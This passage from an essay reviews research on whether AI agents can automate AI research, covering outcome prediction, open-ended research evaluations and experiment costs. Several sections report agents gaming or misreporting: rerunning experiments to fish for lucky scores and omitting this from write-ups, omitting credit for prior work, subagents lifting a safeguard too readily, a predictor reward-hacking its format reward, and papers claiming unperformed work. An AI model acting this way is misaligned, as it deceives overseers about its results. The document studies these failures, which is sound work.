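### Predicting the results of experiments

A more promising approach is to ask a model to predict the experimental result instead of giving an opinion on the idea's merit. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pairs of methods that the same conference paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. The model had to predict, from descriptions of the two methods, which would win on more benchmarks. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, each with at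 least one method too recent for the model to have read about.

On 45 of the harder pairs, the system got 29 right, while the majority vote of five experts per pair got 22 right, about as many as random guessing would. Expert researchers evidently find this kind of prediction very hard, although 45 pairs are too few for a precise comparison.

Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 was right on only about half of the pairs, which Wen and colleagues treat as random guessing. Their scoring makes that doubtful, because a model had to choose the same method when the order of the two was reversed, and any inconsistent answer counted as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) make this point about their own similar test in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. Untrained models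 may therefore be better at picking the right method than the headline comparison suggests, but inconsistent in their answers.

Published papers are an unrepresentative source of ideas because authors mostly publish methods that worked. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 comparisons between a new idea and its baseline, taken from the execution study's unpublished projects. It got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the system can also judge untested ideas.

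To relate these accuracies to the gain formula, suppose again that scores and true values are jointly normal with correlation r. The chance that the score puts two random candidates in the right order is then

½ + arcsin(r)/π.

An accuracy of 77% corresponds to r = 0.75, and 63.6% to r = 0.41. These conversions are rough because the studies leave out ties and count inconsistent answers as errors.

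A search has to judge programs that its own agents wrote, not methods from published papers. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two such programs without running them, using 18,438 pairs from 26 machine learning tasks. The better of two models, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 61.5% of the time, which corresponds to r = 0.35. A rule that always chose the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. The models did best when they received a written analysis of the data as well as the code. Ranking more than two programs at once was harder. The model put the best one first only 31.1% of the time, and its rankings correlated with the true ones at about 0.23.

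Even so, predictions of this quality can speed up a search that still runs experiments. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a judge to an existing research agent from Meta. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, the judge compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. The judge saw the code and the scores of earlier programs. It used the same language model that wrote the candidates, so any improvement came from the selection. The team ran the agent ten times on each of 20 tasks, with 24 hours on one GPU per run.

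| Way of choosing one candidate in 15 | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Model judge | 0.711 |
| Model judge with small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 |

The last row is an upper bound, because the team didn't count the runs of the 14 losing candidates against the agent's budget. The judge alone achieved 42% of the possible gain. Adding small, crude pilot experiments raised this to 70%, because they gave the judge a lot of information that it didn't get from the code. The pilots ran within the same 24 hours, so the agent that used them was slower at first, but it overtook the others by the end.

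The strongest predictions so far are in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which assembled 2,653 experiments from nine settings, including small pre-training runs, reinforcement learning on code and faster model serving. Claude Opus 5 then predicted the effect of changes whose results it had not seen. Across five of the settings, its predicted ranking had an average correlation with the measured one of 0.51 without any experimental records, and 0.77 after it read the records of earlier experiments in the same setting.

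Records from other settings also helped. Across five kinds of pre-training, they raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, even though the model was given no results from the setting it was predicting. In one of these settings, though, the overall ranking improved but the model's choice of the best three candidates in 16 got slightly worse.

A correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 without any records is much higher than the sceptic's argument allows. Part of the improvement over earlier studies may come from better models. In one setting, the correlations for 13 models without records ranged from −0.36 to 0.62, with Claude Opus 5 the highest. The candidates may also have differed more in quality, which makes them easier to rank. For small training experiments of this kind, signals obtained without new experiments are no longer weak.

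But the predictor's knowledge came from experiments, whether through published research or through the records in its prompt. Extra reasoning helped much less than adding records. In the same setting, increasing Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. Predictors are vicarious selectors in Campbell's sense. They let a search reuse the results of earlier trials, and they are least reliable where nobody has tried anything similar.

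### What makes a criterion strong

A search criterion needs more than a good correlation with value at the start. As the candidates improve and become more alike, it also needs *resolution*, the ability to distinguish candidates that are nearly equal. Mule and colleagues sorted their pairs by the gap between the two results, measured in standard deviations of all the results on the benchmark. Their best model was right on 71% of pairs about one standard deviation apart and on about 85% of pairs two or three apart. They left out pairs less than 0.8 standard deviations apart, which would make up most of the choices late in a search.

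A predictor's correlation with value can fall sharply when candidates become more similar in value. Suppose the correlation is 0.77 on a varied set of candidates, and the values of later candidates vary only a quarter as much. If the predictor's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.29.

A score can also stop distinguishing between candidates when it reaches its maximum. In their search for programs that solve logic puzzles, Zhang and colleagues tried ranking candidates by the share of 320-variable puzzles they solved, a score they chose because they expected it to saturate. After 62 new programs, the largest puzzles the search could usually solve still had 453 variables, the same as at the start. The main version of their system, which kept adding new scoring rules, had reached 905 variables after 56 programs. These are single runs, but the lack of progress is easy to explain,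 because the score can't reward further improvement once a program solves nearly all the small puzzles.

The prediction studies provide the least evidence about resistance to exploitation. Wen and colleagues checked their system for superficial preferences by adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing methods and by having a language model suggest 289 other features that might sway the predictions. When a feature pointed to the wrong method, the system's average accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 81.3% when it pointed to the right one. The system is therefore fairly robust on ideas that weren't written to influence it. A search would be a harder test, because a trained proposer would learn to write ideas that the system overrates.

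While training one of their predictors, Mule and colleagues rewarded it for correct answers and for following a format that included its reasoning. The model learned to get the format reward without including the reasoning. When they penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before answering. Si and colleagues and several later teams propose using predictors as rewards for training models to generate ideas. Until someone has tested a predictor against a proposer trained to score well on it, its accuracy on ordinary ideas probably overestimates how well it would work as a reward.

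The remaining requirement is that the signal not take too much compute, and a predictor's total has to include the experiments behind it. Wang and colleagues ran eight-round searches in which the model chose three of the available candidates to test in each round, 24 in all. Starting with 244 records from the same setting improved the best result by 15.8%. At that setting's average GPU time per experiment, the 24 tests would take about 430 GPU-hours and the 244 records about 4,400. Collecting the records for one such search wouldn't be worthwhile, but a laboratory that already has them, or can reuse them in many searches, gets the benefit for almost no added compute per search.

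A team can also use a weak signal to choose what to test with a stronger, more expensive one. Suppose it has the budget for only ten experiments, whose results have a correlation of 0.9 with value. It also has a judge whose ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with value and which can rate 1,000 ideas at almost no cost. Testing ten random ideas and keeping the best gains 1.4 standard deviations, and taking the judge's top-rated idea out of 1,000 gains 1.3. If the judge instead picks the ten ideas to test, and its errors are independent of the experiments' errors, the gain is about 2.3. A criterion too weak to guide a search by itself can therefore add a lot to a search that ends in a real test. The sceptic's conclusion holds best where no such test exists because nobody has agreed on what would count as success.

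## Tests in which the agent must judge its own progress

Without an agreed test, a researcher has to judge whether a result is good, whether an approach has failed and when the work is finished. Several evaluations in 2026 left some or all of these decisions to AI agents. In the easier ones, the agent still had a score to raise but had to invent its own method and report honestly what it had achieved. In the hardest, the agent received only a research question.

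### Inventing a training method

InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a machine learning technique as good as one that human researchers recently published. Owen and Bye (2026) present its first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026).

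Methods such as GRPO give each attempt at a problem a single score, which doesn't tell the model where it went wrong. SDPO makes use of more detailed feedback, such as a correct solution. The model first attempts the problem without feedback. The same model then goes over that attempt with the feedback in its prompt, and gives less probability to the tokens that now look like mistakes. Training moves the original probabilities towards these better-informed ones. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), which builds on SDPO, writes the quantity that training reduces in a form equivalent to

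loss = Σ KL( p(next token | problem, attempt so far) ‖ p(next token | problem, feedback, attempt so far) ),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the attempt. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. Each update changes only the first set and treats the second as a fixed target. The model thus gets guidance on every token without a stronger model to teach it, and, as *MulFeRL* (2026) points out, without a separate reward model.

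GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper, and the testers cut off the agents' internet access. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training method that beat a strong baseline. The agents had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and continue until they succeeded or gave up.

Neither Sol nor Fable came close to SDPO. Sol achieved a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. This was 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline on a generous reading. But Sol's method made training much slower, and when the testers compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable's method brought no real gain.

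Both agents also repeated near-identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. Owen and Bye report that both models recognised in their transcripts that this would falsely inflate their results. Fable said it was doing its reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics. Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups described their methods' mechanisms in detail, though the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind the methods.

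The measurements were good enough to show that Fable's method didn't work. The problem was that the agent also decided which runs to count and how to describe them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the agents' research, which removes some of the benefit of automating it.

SDPO is a demanding standard because it comes from a project that succeeded. Many human attempts to invent a training method presumably produce smaller gains or fail, and Owen and Bye's summary doesn't compare the agents with a human team given the same 3,000 GPU-hours. These agents didn't match one good paper, but we can't infer from this how they compare with researchers in general.

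### When the model already knows the answer

While Epoch was preparing its results, new models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Testing them could no longer show whether a model can invent the method, but it could help show whether a model can make the method work. An agent's chance of success is p × q, where p is the chance that it thinks of a good idea and q is the chance that it then makes the idea work. A failure in the original test could come from a low p or a low q. When a model already knows the idea, p is close to 1, so a failure mostly reflects a low q.

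GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO or say that its method came from existing work, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented another change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original paper's score.

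This is good evidence that execution is a separate bottleneck. It doesn't give a clean estimate of q, because the newer models may have only partly remembered the method, and nobody had told them to use it. Giving Fable 5 the full text is a fairer test of execution, though reproducing a paper's exact score can be hard for people too.

Fable 5.1's attempt also suggests that execution and judgement are hard to separate. Since SDPO works, the negative results probably came from a bug or a bad setting, but the agent dropped the method. A crash, the usual failure in Si and colleagues' experiments, is obvious, but a slightly wrong implementation that still runs looks the same as a bad idea.

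### Rare successes

An agent that usually fails can still be useful if someone can tell when it succeeds. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5 three attempts at each of five research tasks taken from published papers. Each attempt had one GPU for up to 24 hours, and the papers' own evaluation scripts graded the results. The agent improved on the supplied baselines in one attempt out of 15 and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. But in its one success, it beat the human reference solution for a "spotlight" paper at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

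If every attempt had an independent 1-in-15 chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success about half the time, and 34 would do so 90% of the time. This is a rough guide, since the tasks differ and some may be beyond the agent. Still, a laboratory could tolerate many failures if an evaluation script picked out the successful attempt. If the output were 34 papers on an open question, someone would have to read them to find the good one.

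### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced *shadow evaluations*, the most open-ended of these tests, in which human experts did that reading. An agent gets the central research question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have memorised the findings and can't look them up, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

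The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers for blind peer review, which is a noisy signal. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances, which is best-of-N selection on a weak score.

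Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled through changes to its weights. The second was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions about table rows from labelled examples in their input. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples. The task was to design an alarm that detects harmful changes in the data, ignores harmless ones and uses some property specific to these models.

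Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with full internet access. For each question, it had $3,000 of API credit and a separate GPU allowance. The original authors had helped set budgets large enough for a substantial answer. The original deadline was five days, but the team added a sixth after both agents submitted drafts that had scored below the acceptance level in the agents' own reviews.

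| Criterion | Personality traits | Alarm for TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The engineering went much better. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed rented machines that kept crashing. When a replication seemed to reverse the TabPFN paper's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, but this never happened.

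The agents' first ideas were also good. The researchers who wrote the two original papers found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own early approaches. In the personality study, the agent even produced a small result that interested its reviewer. Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect. In terms of the best-of-N formula, the average quality of the candidates was respectable, and most of the damage occurred when selecting among them.

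### Dropping ideas on weak evidence

The agent working on TabPFN rejected all six approaches it considered in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that the detector it had been asked for could not exist, and spent the remaining time on a paper about this negative result. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work.

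Some invented numbers show the size of the leap. Suppose each of six approaches has a 20% chance of working, and a quick experiment detects a working approach half the time and wrongly approves a useless one 5% of the time. After one failed experiment, the chance that the approach works falls only from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 12%.

If all six approaches fail their tests, and the approaches are independent, there is still a 52% chance that at least one of them works, down from 74% before any tests. If the experiments could detect nine out of ten working approaches, that chance would be 14%. An agent with most of its time left could have run such experiments, which were most worth running for the more ambitious ideas.

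In the personality study, the agent made the opposite mistake. It planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but after the first gave basic positive results, the agent ignored the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. The team had seen agents commit too early in trial runs, so it had banned them from starting to write during the first 48 hours. But a subagent could lift the ban by rating the exploration as sufficient, and it did so at the first request.

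Kirgis and colleagues observed that the agents always began with their most ambitious hypothesis and then moved to less ambitious ones. The agents ran a small test of each early idea on synthetic or hand-picked data, and each idea failed. Modest claims are easier than ambitious ones to support with a weak test, so this procedure tends to select the least interesting idea. Kirgis and colleagues quote David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, as saying that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

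Claude Fable 5 also overreacted to small samples when the team asked it to improve the harness using the logs of the trial runs. It made broad changes based on a single example and swapped rules around without fixing the main problems.

### Reviews that named the faults

Both agents received repeated criticism from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and reviewed each draft against the conference's criteria. The personality paper's rating rose from 3 to 4 out of 10 over four reviews. The TabPFN paper received 4 out of 10 in all ten of its reviews.

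The agents' self-reviews found many of the faults that the human experts later found. Africa complained that the traits in the study looked hand-picked, the same word the agent had used in its last self-review. Another self-review had warned that the failures of six hand-designed statistics did not establish a general negative result, which was Nguyen's main objection. But the self-reviews listed the serious faults among about 10 to 20 weaknesses, and the agents treated them much like the minor ones. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers accurately described how little they had shown.

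Neither agent went back and started again. Both could have given a subagent a clean start with no record of the failed approaches, but they rarely did. The design may have discouraged restarting a little, because it required a paper and did not let the agents abstain. Even so, a researcher with days left would probably have tried another approach before writing one.

A list of weaknesses leaves the agent to find a new direction itself. The critic that restarted Amazon's stalled book-recommendation search was more useful because it told the researcher agent what to try next. More experience doesn't necessarily help an agent find a new direction either. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times. The models did not improve, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned.

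The team pointed out that the evidence doesn't show whether AI reviewers are already good enough to guide research, which would mean that only the response to their reviews is lacking. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Measuring how well the ratings track quality would require the reviewer to also grade some good papers without knowing which they were.

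The Stanford Agentic Reviewer clearly failed as a reviewing tool. It recommended acceptance for all four drafts the agents sent it, and both agents cited this in their final reports, although their other reviewers were far more negative. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that the tool "cannot be trusted in isolation". The paper's test, ResearchArena, takes agents from choosing an idea to finishing a paper, and also uses reviewers who inspect the code and results behind each paper.

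A larger study supports checking a paper's code and data as well as its text. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes 936 studies that AI agents produced over 12 weeks on broad themes that people had chosen. When the evaluation relied on the text alone, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in their code. Running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. The reviewing subagent in the shadow evaluations saw only a PDF, so it could not have caught such errors.

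### Whether more compute would have helped

ResearchArena also claims that compute was not the bottleneck, and results from other tests mostly support this. The two agents in the shadow evaluations spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 API credit and also had GPU credit left. In ResearchGym, performance levelled off after about nine of the 24 hours. On PostTrainBench, a test of automated post-training, GPT-5.5 often stopped early, and its testers had to tell it to continue each time.

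Unspent money is weak evidence by itself, because an agent that plans badly may also spend too much. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It tried one hypothesis after another and began a larger test of a promising one only when most of the money was gone. A few hundred dollars remained for writing the paper. More credit would surely have allowed better experiments here, but so would better planning, at no extra cost.

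Earlier models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 also planned poorly. *InnovatorBench* reported that they were impatient and managed resources badly. Its agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best performance, so those that stopped early did worse than they could have.

The two shadow papers took months of work and far more GPU time than the agents used. But the agents had only one question from each paper, and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments. More runs on the same hand-picked data would not have answered those objections. ResearchArena's claim is therefore plausible for projects of this size. The tests provide little evidence about research on large models, where a single informative experiment may exceed the whole budget of these tests.

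### How far the objections reach

Two papers are a tiny sample. Even if each paper had a 78% chance of acceptance, both would be rejected about 5% of the time. InnovationEval compared its agents with a single human technique, and ResearchGym had five tasks. None of these studies is enough to estimate how often agents would succeed at AI research in general. Their detailed findings are more reliable, because a log of an agent abandoning six approaches in 14 hours is direct evidence of what that agent did. It remains uncertain whether other agents would do the same on other questions.

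The shadow reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. They had also co-authored the evaluation or the original papers, and some of the team that ran the evaluation are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A blind reviewer might have rated the papers' originality higher. But bias is unlikely to have caused the rejections, because the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance and both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them without a review.

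The study of 936 agent-run projects included a blind comparison with recent human preprints. The agents' work scored higher on rigour, clarity and careful claims, but lower on novelty and significance. By the study's count, 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents'. The agents' higher score for rigour shows that the poor experiments in the two shadow papers are not typical of everything agents produce.

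A better harness might have obtained better work from the same model. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, an outside expert says that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter harness could solve some of the problems. A reader commenting on the team's own summary, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, likewise noted that budgeting time, calling in critics and deciding when to stop depend on the harness as well as the model.

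The run with Sol in Codex partly addresses this. Nearly all the failures recurred with a different model and harness, although Sol found a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial changes. But the team had put less work into that harness, and neither version forced the agent to start again after repeated rejections. Poor backtracking may therefore be easy to fix. I put more weight on the failure to tell a weak experiment from a strong one, since an agent that is made to start again must still decide which new ideas to keep.

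TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's own estimate that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. OpenAI says the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a newer benchmark of 25 machine learning problems in which agents must devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the benchmark's target.

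A test at Carnegie Mellon University included some of the strongest recent models. According to Inc. Russia, nine AI systems each worked on 15 open problems set by specialists from US national laboratories, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all of the specialists' conditions. The judge found breaches of scientific integrity in 114 of them, most often claims about work the agent had not done. Some papers contained figures that contradicted the agent's own logs. The slowest systems did poorly, but they were also different models, so this doesn't show that extra time is useless.

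GPT-6 Astra had 11 papers free of such breaches, GPT-5.6 Sol had six and Claude Opus 5.5 had four. The other six systems had none. Because GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, these counts are weaker evidence of progress in honest reporting. The human scientists agreed with this judge on the direction of the research in every case, but on scientific quality in only about two thirds.

Kirgis and colleagues found that their main agents did not misrepresent results and caught five cases in which subagents had. The researchers had told the agents to check the subagents' work, which may have helped. But agents inflated results in InnovationEval, and most of the Carnegie Mellon papers contained false claims, so the evidence that outside checking is needed comes from more than one harness and more than one set of graders. The explanation that agents lack creativity has much weaker support. It is based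 on a handful of logs, and the evaluation's co-authors disagree about it. Some prefer to say that the agents reasoned badly or became locked into their first conclusions.

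## What experiments cost and how that limits search

Even with good ideas and a reliable score, a search can test only as many candidates as its budget allows. The *evaluation cost* is the compute, time and money needed to score one candidate. It ranges from a fraction of a cent in some kinds of AI research to tens of millions of dollars in others.

### The price of one test

The table compares the costs of five experiments, assuming a price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a common data-centre GPU. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the same price for its experiments. Some of the experiments in the table ran on other GPUs, so the costs are rough.

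| Experiment | GPU time | Cost | Number for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing a GPU kernel | about 1 second | $0.0007 | 1,440,000 |
| Training run in autoresearch | 5 minutes | $0.21 | 4,800 |
| Post-training run in Anthropic's study of alignment failures | 30 minutes | $1.25 | 800 |
| Pre-training run in Si and colleagues' search | 25 minutes on 8 GPUs | $8.33 | 120 |
| Pre-training the largest Llama 3.1 model | 30.84 million hours | $77 million | none |

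A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. The first row assumes that each call takes a millisecond and that a timing averages 1,000 calls. The last row uses the GPU time that Meta published for its 405-billion-parameter model of 2024, which equals about 370 million five-minute runs. A laboratory can do very few runs of that size, so it has to base nearly all its choices on smaller experiments.

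GPU time is only part of the cost. The best model in TasteVal cost $282 per attempt on average, of which at most $100 went to the GPU and the rest to language model calls. For a five-minute training run, writing the edit may well cost more than testing it.

Search is also limited by how long experiments take. Karpathy's agent completed 126 experiments in one night, according to VentureBeat. At five minutes each, that is 10.5 hours and about $26 of GPU time. A single experiment in Amazon's book-recommendation system could take longer than all 126 combined. More GPUs shorten the wait but give the search fewer chances to learn from its results. On one GPU, 4,800 five-minute runs take 17 days, and each can build on all the earlier ones. On 100 GPUs they take four hours, but they run in 48 batches, and each run can build only on earlier batches.

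If one run costs c and the system runs each candidate k times, a budget B pays for

N = B ÷ (k × c)

candidates. In a single round of best-of-N, a lower c helps less than one might expect. With a perfect score, the best of 120 candidates is expected to be 2.57 standard deviations above average, and the best of 4,800 is 3.67 above. Making the test 40 times cheaper therefore raises the gain by 43%. If the cheaper test has a correlation with true value below 0.70, the 4,800 cheap tests gain less than the 120 exact ones.

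### New candidates or repeated runs

Two training runs of the same recipe give different results, so a team with a fixed budget can either test more candidates or repeat runs to average out the noise.

Suppose the budget is 1,000 runs, true values have a variance of 1, and the noise in a single run has a variance of 9. Averaging k runs divides the noise variance by k, so the correlation between score and value is

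r = 1 ÷ √(1 + 9/k).

The budget covers 1,000/k candidates. Putting both into the best-of-N formula gives

gain = m(1,000/k) ÷ √(1 + 9/k),

where m(N) is again the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Runs per candidate | Candidates | m(N) | √(1 + 9/k) | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.2414 | √10 = 3.1623 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.5076 | √1.9 = 1.3784 | 1.82 |
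| 100 | 10 | 1.5388 | √1.09 = 1.0440 | 1.47 |

If the team tests 1,000 candidates with one run each, most of the winner's score is luck. At 100 runs each, the team can test only ten candidates, and although it will almost certainly identify the best one, the best of ten isn't very good. Among equal splits, about 50 candidates with 20 runs each gives the largest gain, 1.87, but anything from 10 to 40 runs per candidate gains about 1.8 or more.

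With less noise, it is better to test more candidates once than to test fewer candidates repeatedly. If the noise variance is a tenth of the variance in true value, testing 1,000 candidates once gains 3.09, while testing 100 candidates ten times gains 2.50. A team therefore needs to measure its evaluator's noise, which it can do by running one recipe several times. The best split between candidates and repeats also changes as the surviving candidates become more alike.

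### Dropping poor candidates early

An equal split wastes runs on candidates that already look bad. Suppose the team instead uses the same 1,000 runs in two stages, testing 500 candidates once and then giving each of the top 50 ten new runs. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the first stage gains 0.316 × 1.75 ≈ 0.55. The survivors' true values still have a standard deviation of about 0.96, and the average of ten new runs has a correlation of about 0.71 with them. Choosing the best of the 50 adds 0.71 × 0.96 × 2.25 ≈ 1.53. The total gain is about 2.1, which is higher than under any equal split.

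*Successive halving* repeats this kind of cut many times, usually with longer training at each stage instead of repeated runs. With 64 training recipes, it might go as follows:

1. Train all 64 for five minutes and measure their losses.
2. Keep the best 32 and continue each to ten minutes.
3. Keep the best 16 and continue each to 20 minutes.
4. Go on halving the number of recipes and doubling the training time until one recipe has trained for 320 minutes.

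The first stage takes 320 GPU-minutes. Each of the six later stages takes 160, because half as many recipes train for the additional time. The total is 21 GPU-hours, compared with 341 for training all 64 recipes to the end. Gupta and colleagues used the same principle to prune harnesses, cutting 12 runs to five, then two, then one.

The saving depends on early scores predicting final ones. If the best recipe has a 95% chance of surviving each cut, it has a 74% chance of surviving all six. The chance is much lower for some methods because they start slowly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that *Hyperball*, which holds the norm of a model's weight matrices fixed, starts slightly behind the standard method and overtakes it only as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. Successive halving could easily discard it in the first round.

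The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, and most recipes lower it near the end, which makes the loss drop late in training. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers and concluded that a fair comparison has to use scores from the end of training. A team can do this by giving every short run its own complete learning-rate schedule, but then it can't resume the surviving runs where they stopped, and the 64-recipe example takes 37 GPU-hours instead of 21.

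### Spending no budget on separate validation

When the candidates are AI agents that solve problems, a team can also save money by testing each agent on fewer problems. In *RoboPhD*, Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026) go further and argue that a search with a tight budget should skip separate validation.

Most systems of this kind split their problems into training and validation sets. The proposer studies an agent's mistakes on the training problems, while the validation problems yield only a score, which the system uses to decide whether to keep the agent. Withholding the details makes it harder for the proposer to fit its agents to the validation problems, but it also means the proposer can't use those tests to design the next agent.

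Borthwick and colleagues gave each system 1,500 evaluations, each consisting of one agent attempting one problem. GEPA, an established system for improving prompts and agents, could fully test only about seven candidates with 200 validation problems and about 13 with 100. Halving the validation set raised the final test score in all eight comparisons, which covered GEPA and an adapted version of autoresearch on four tasks.

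RoboPhD has no validation set. In each round, three agents attempt the same 20 training problems, drawn at random. A language model studies their mistakes and writes a new agent for the next round. The results also update each agent's Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. If agents a and b have ratings R_a and R_b, the expected result for a is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400)),

and its rating changes by 32 × (actual result − E), where a win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. Ratings carry over from round to round, so evidence accumulates even though each contest is small.

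The contests are very noisy. If three agents have true accuracies of 70%, 69% and 68%, the best one comes first in only 45% of rounds, compared with 33% for random choice. Borthwick and colleagues accept this noise because doing so leaves enough budget for about 21 rounds, and they expect to gain more from exploring new designs than from ranking existing ones accurately.

The best plan depends on how much the candidates differ, so this need not conflict with the 1,000-run example, where testing everything once was the worst plan. On 20 problems, the score of an agent with a true accuracy of 65% has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The score's correlation with true accuracy is 0.68 if the agents' true accuracies have a standard deviation of ten points, but only 0.18 if that standard deviation is two points. RoboPhD's searches began with very simple agents and improved them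 a great deal, so small tests could still guide the searches.

| Task | Starting agent | RoboPhD | Adapted autoresearch | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 27.8% | 65.8% | 54.2% | 58.5% |
| Database queries | 52.2% | 64.5% | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| Questions about financial filings | 17.7% | 50.4% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| Cloud scheduling (cost, lower is better) | 96.5 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 89.3 |

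RoboPhD won on three of the four tasks, but it differs from the other systems in more than its lack of validation. It also tests each new agent on problems from an earlier round and lets the language model revise the agent before it competes. Without that step, its score on financial filings fell to 41.2%, well below autoresearch's. Even with the step, its 2.2-point lead on that task is within the sampling error of a 922-question test. The eight comparisons are good evidence that 200 validation problems were too many for this budget. The case for using none is weaker, because Borthwick and colleagues base it partly on the improvement when the number was cut from 200 to 100.

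These evaluations required no model training, but each ARC-AGI attempt could cost up to $0.25 in model fees, so 1,500 attempts could cost up to $375.

### Whether small results carry over to large models

Using a smaller model usually saves the most compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, needs about a hundredth of the compute.

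The best evidence that such experiments are useful comes from work on choosing training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on 25 collections of text. The ranking from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two collections would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. Under the same normality assumptions as before, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.81 between results at the two sizes.

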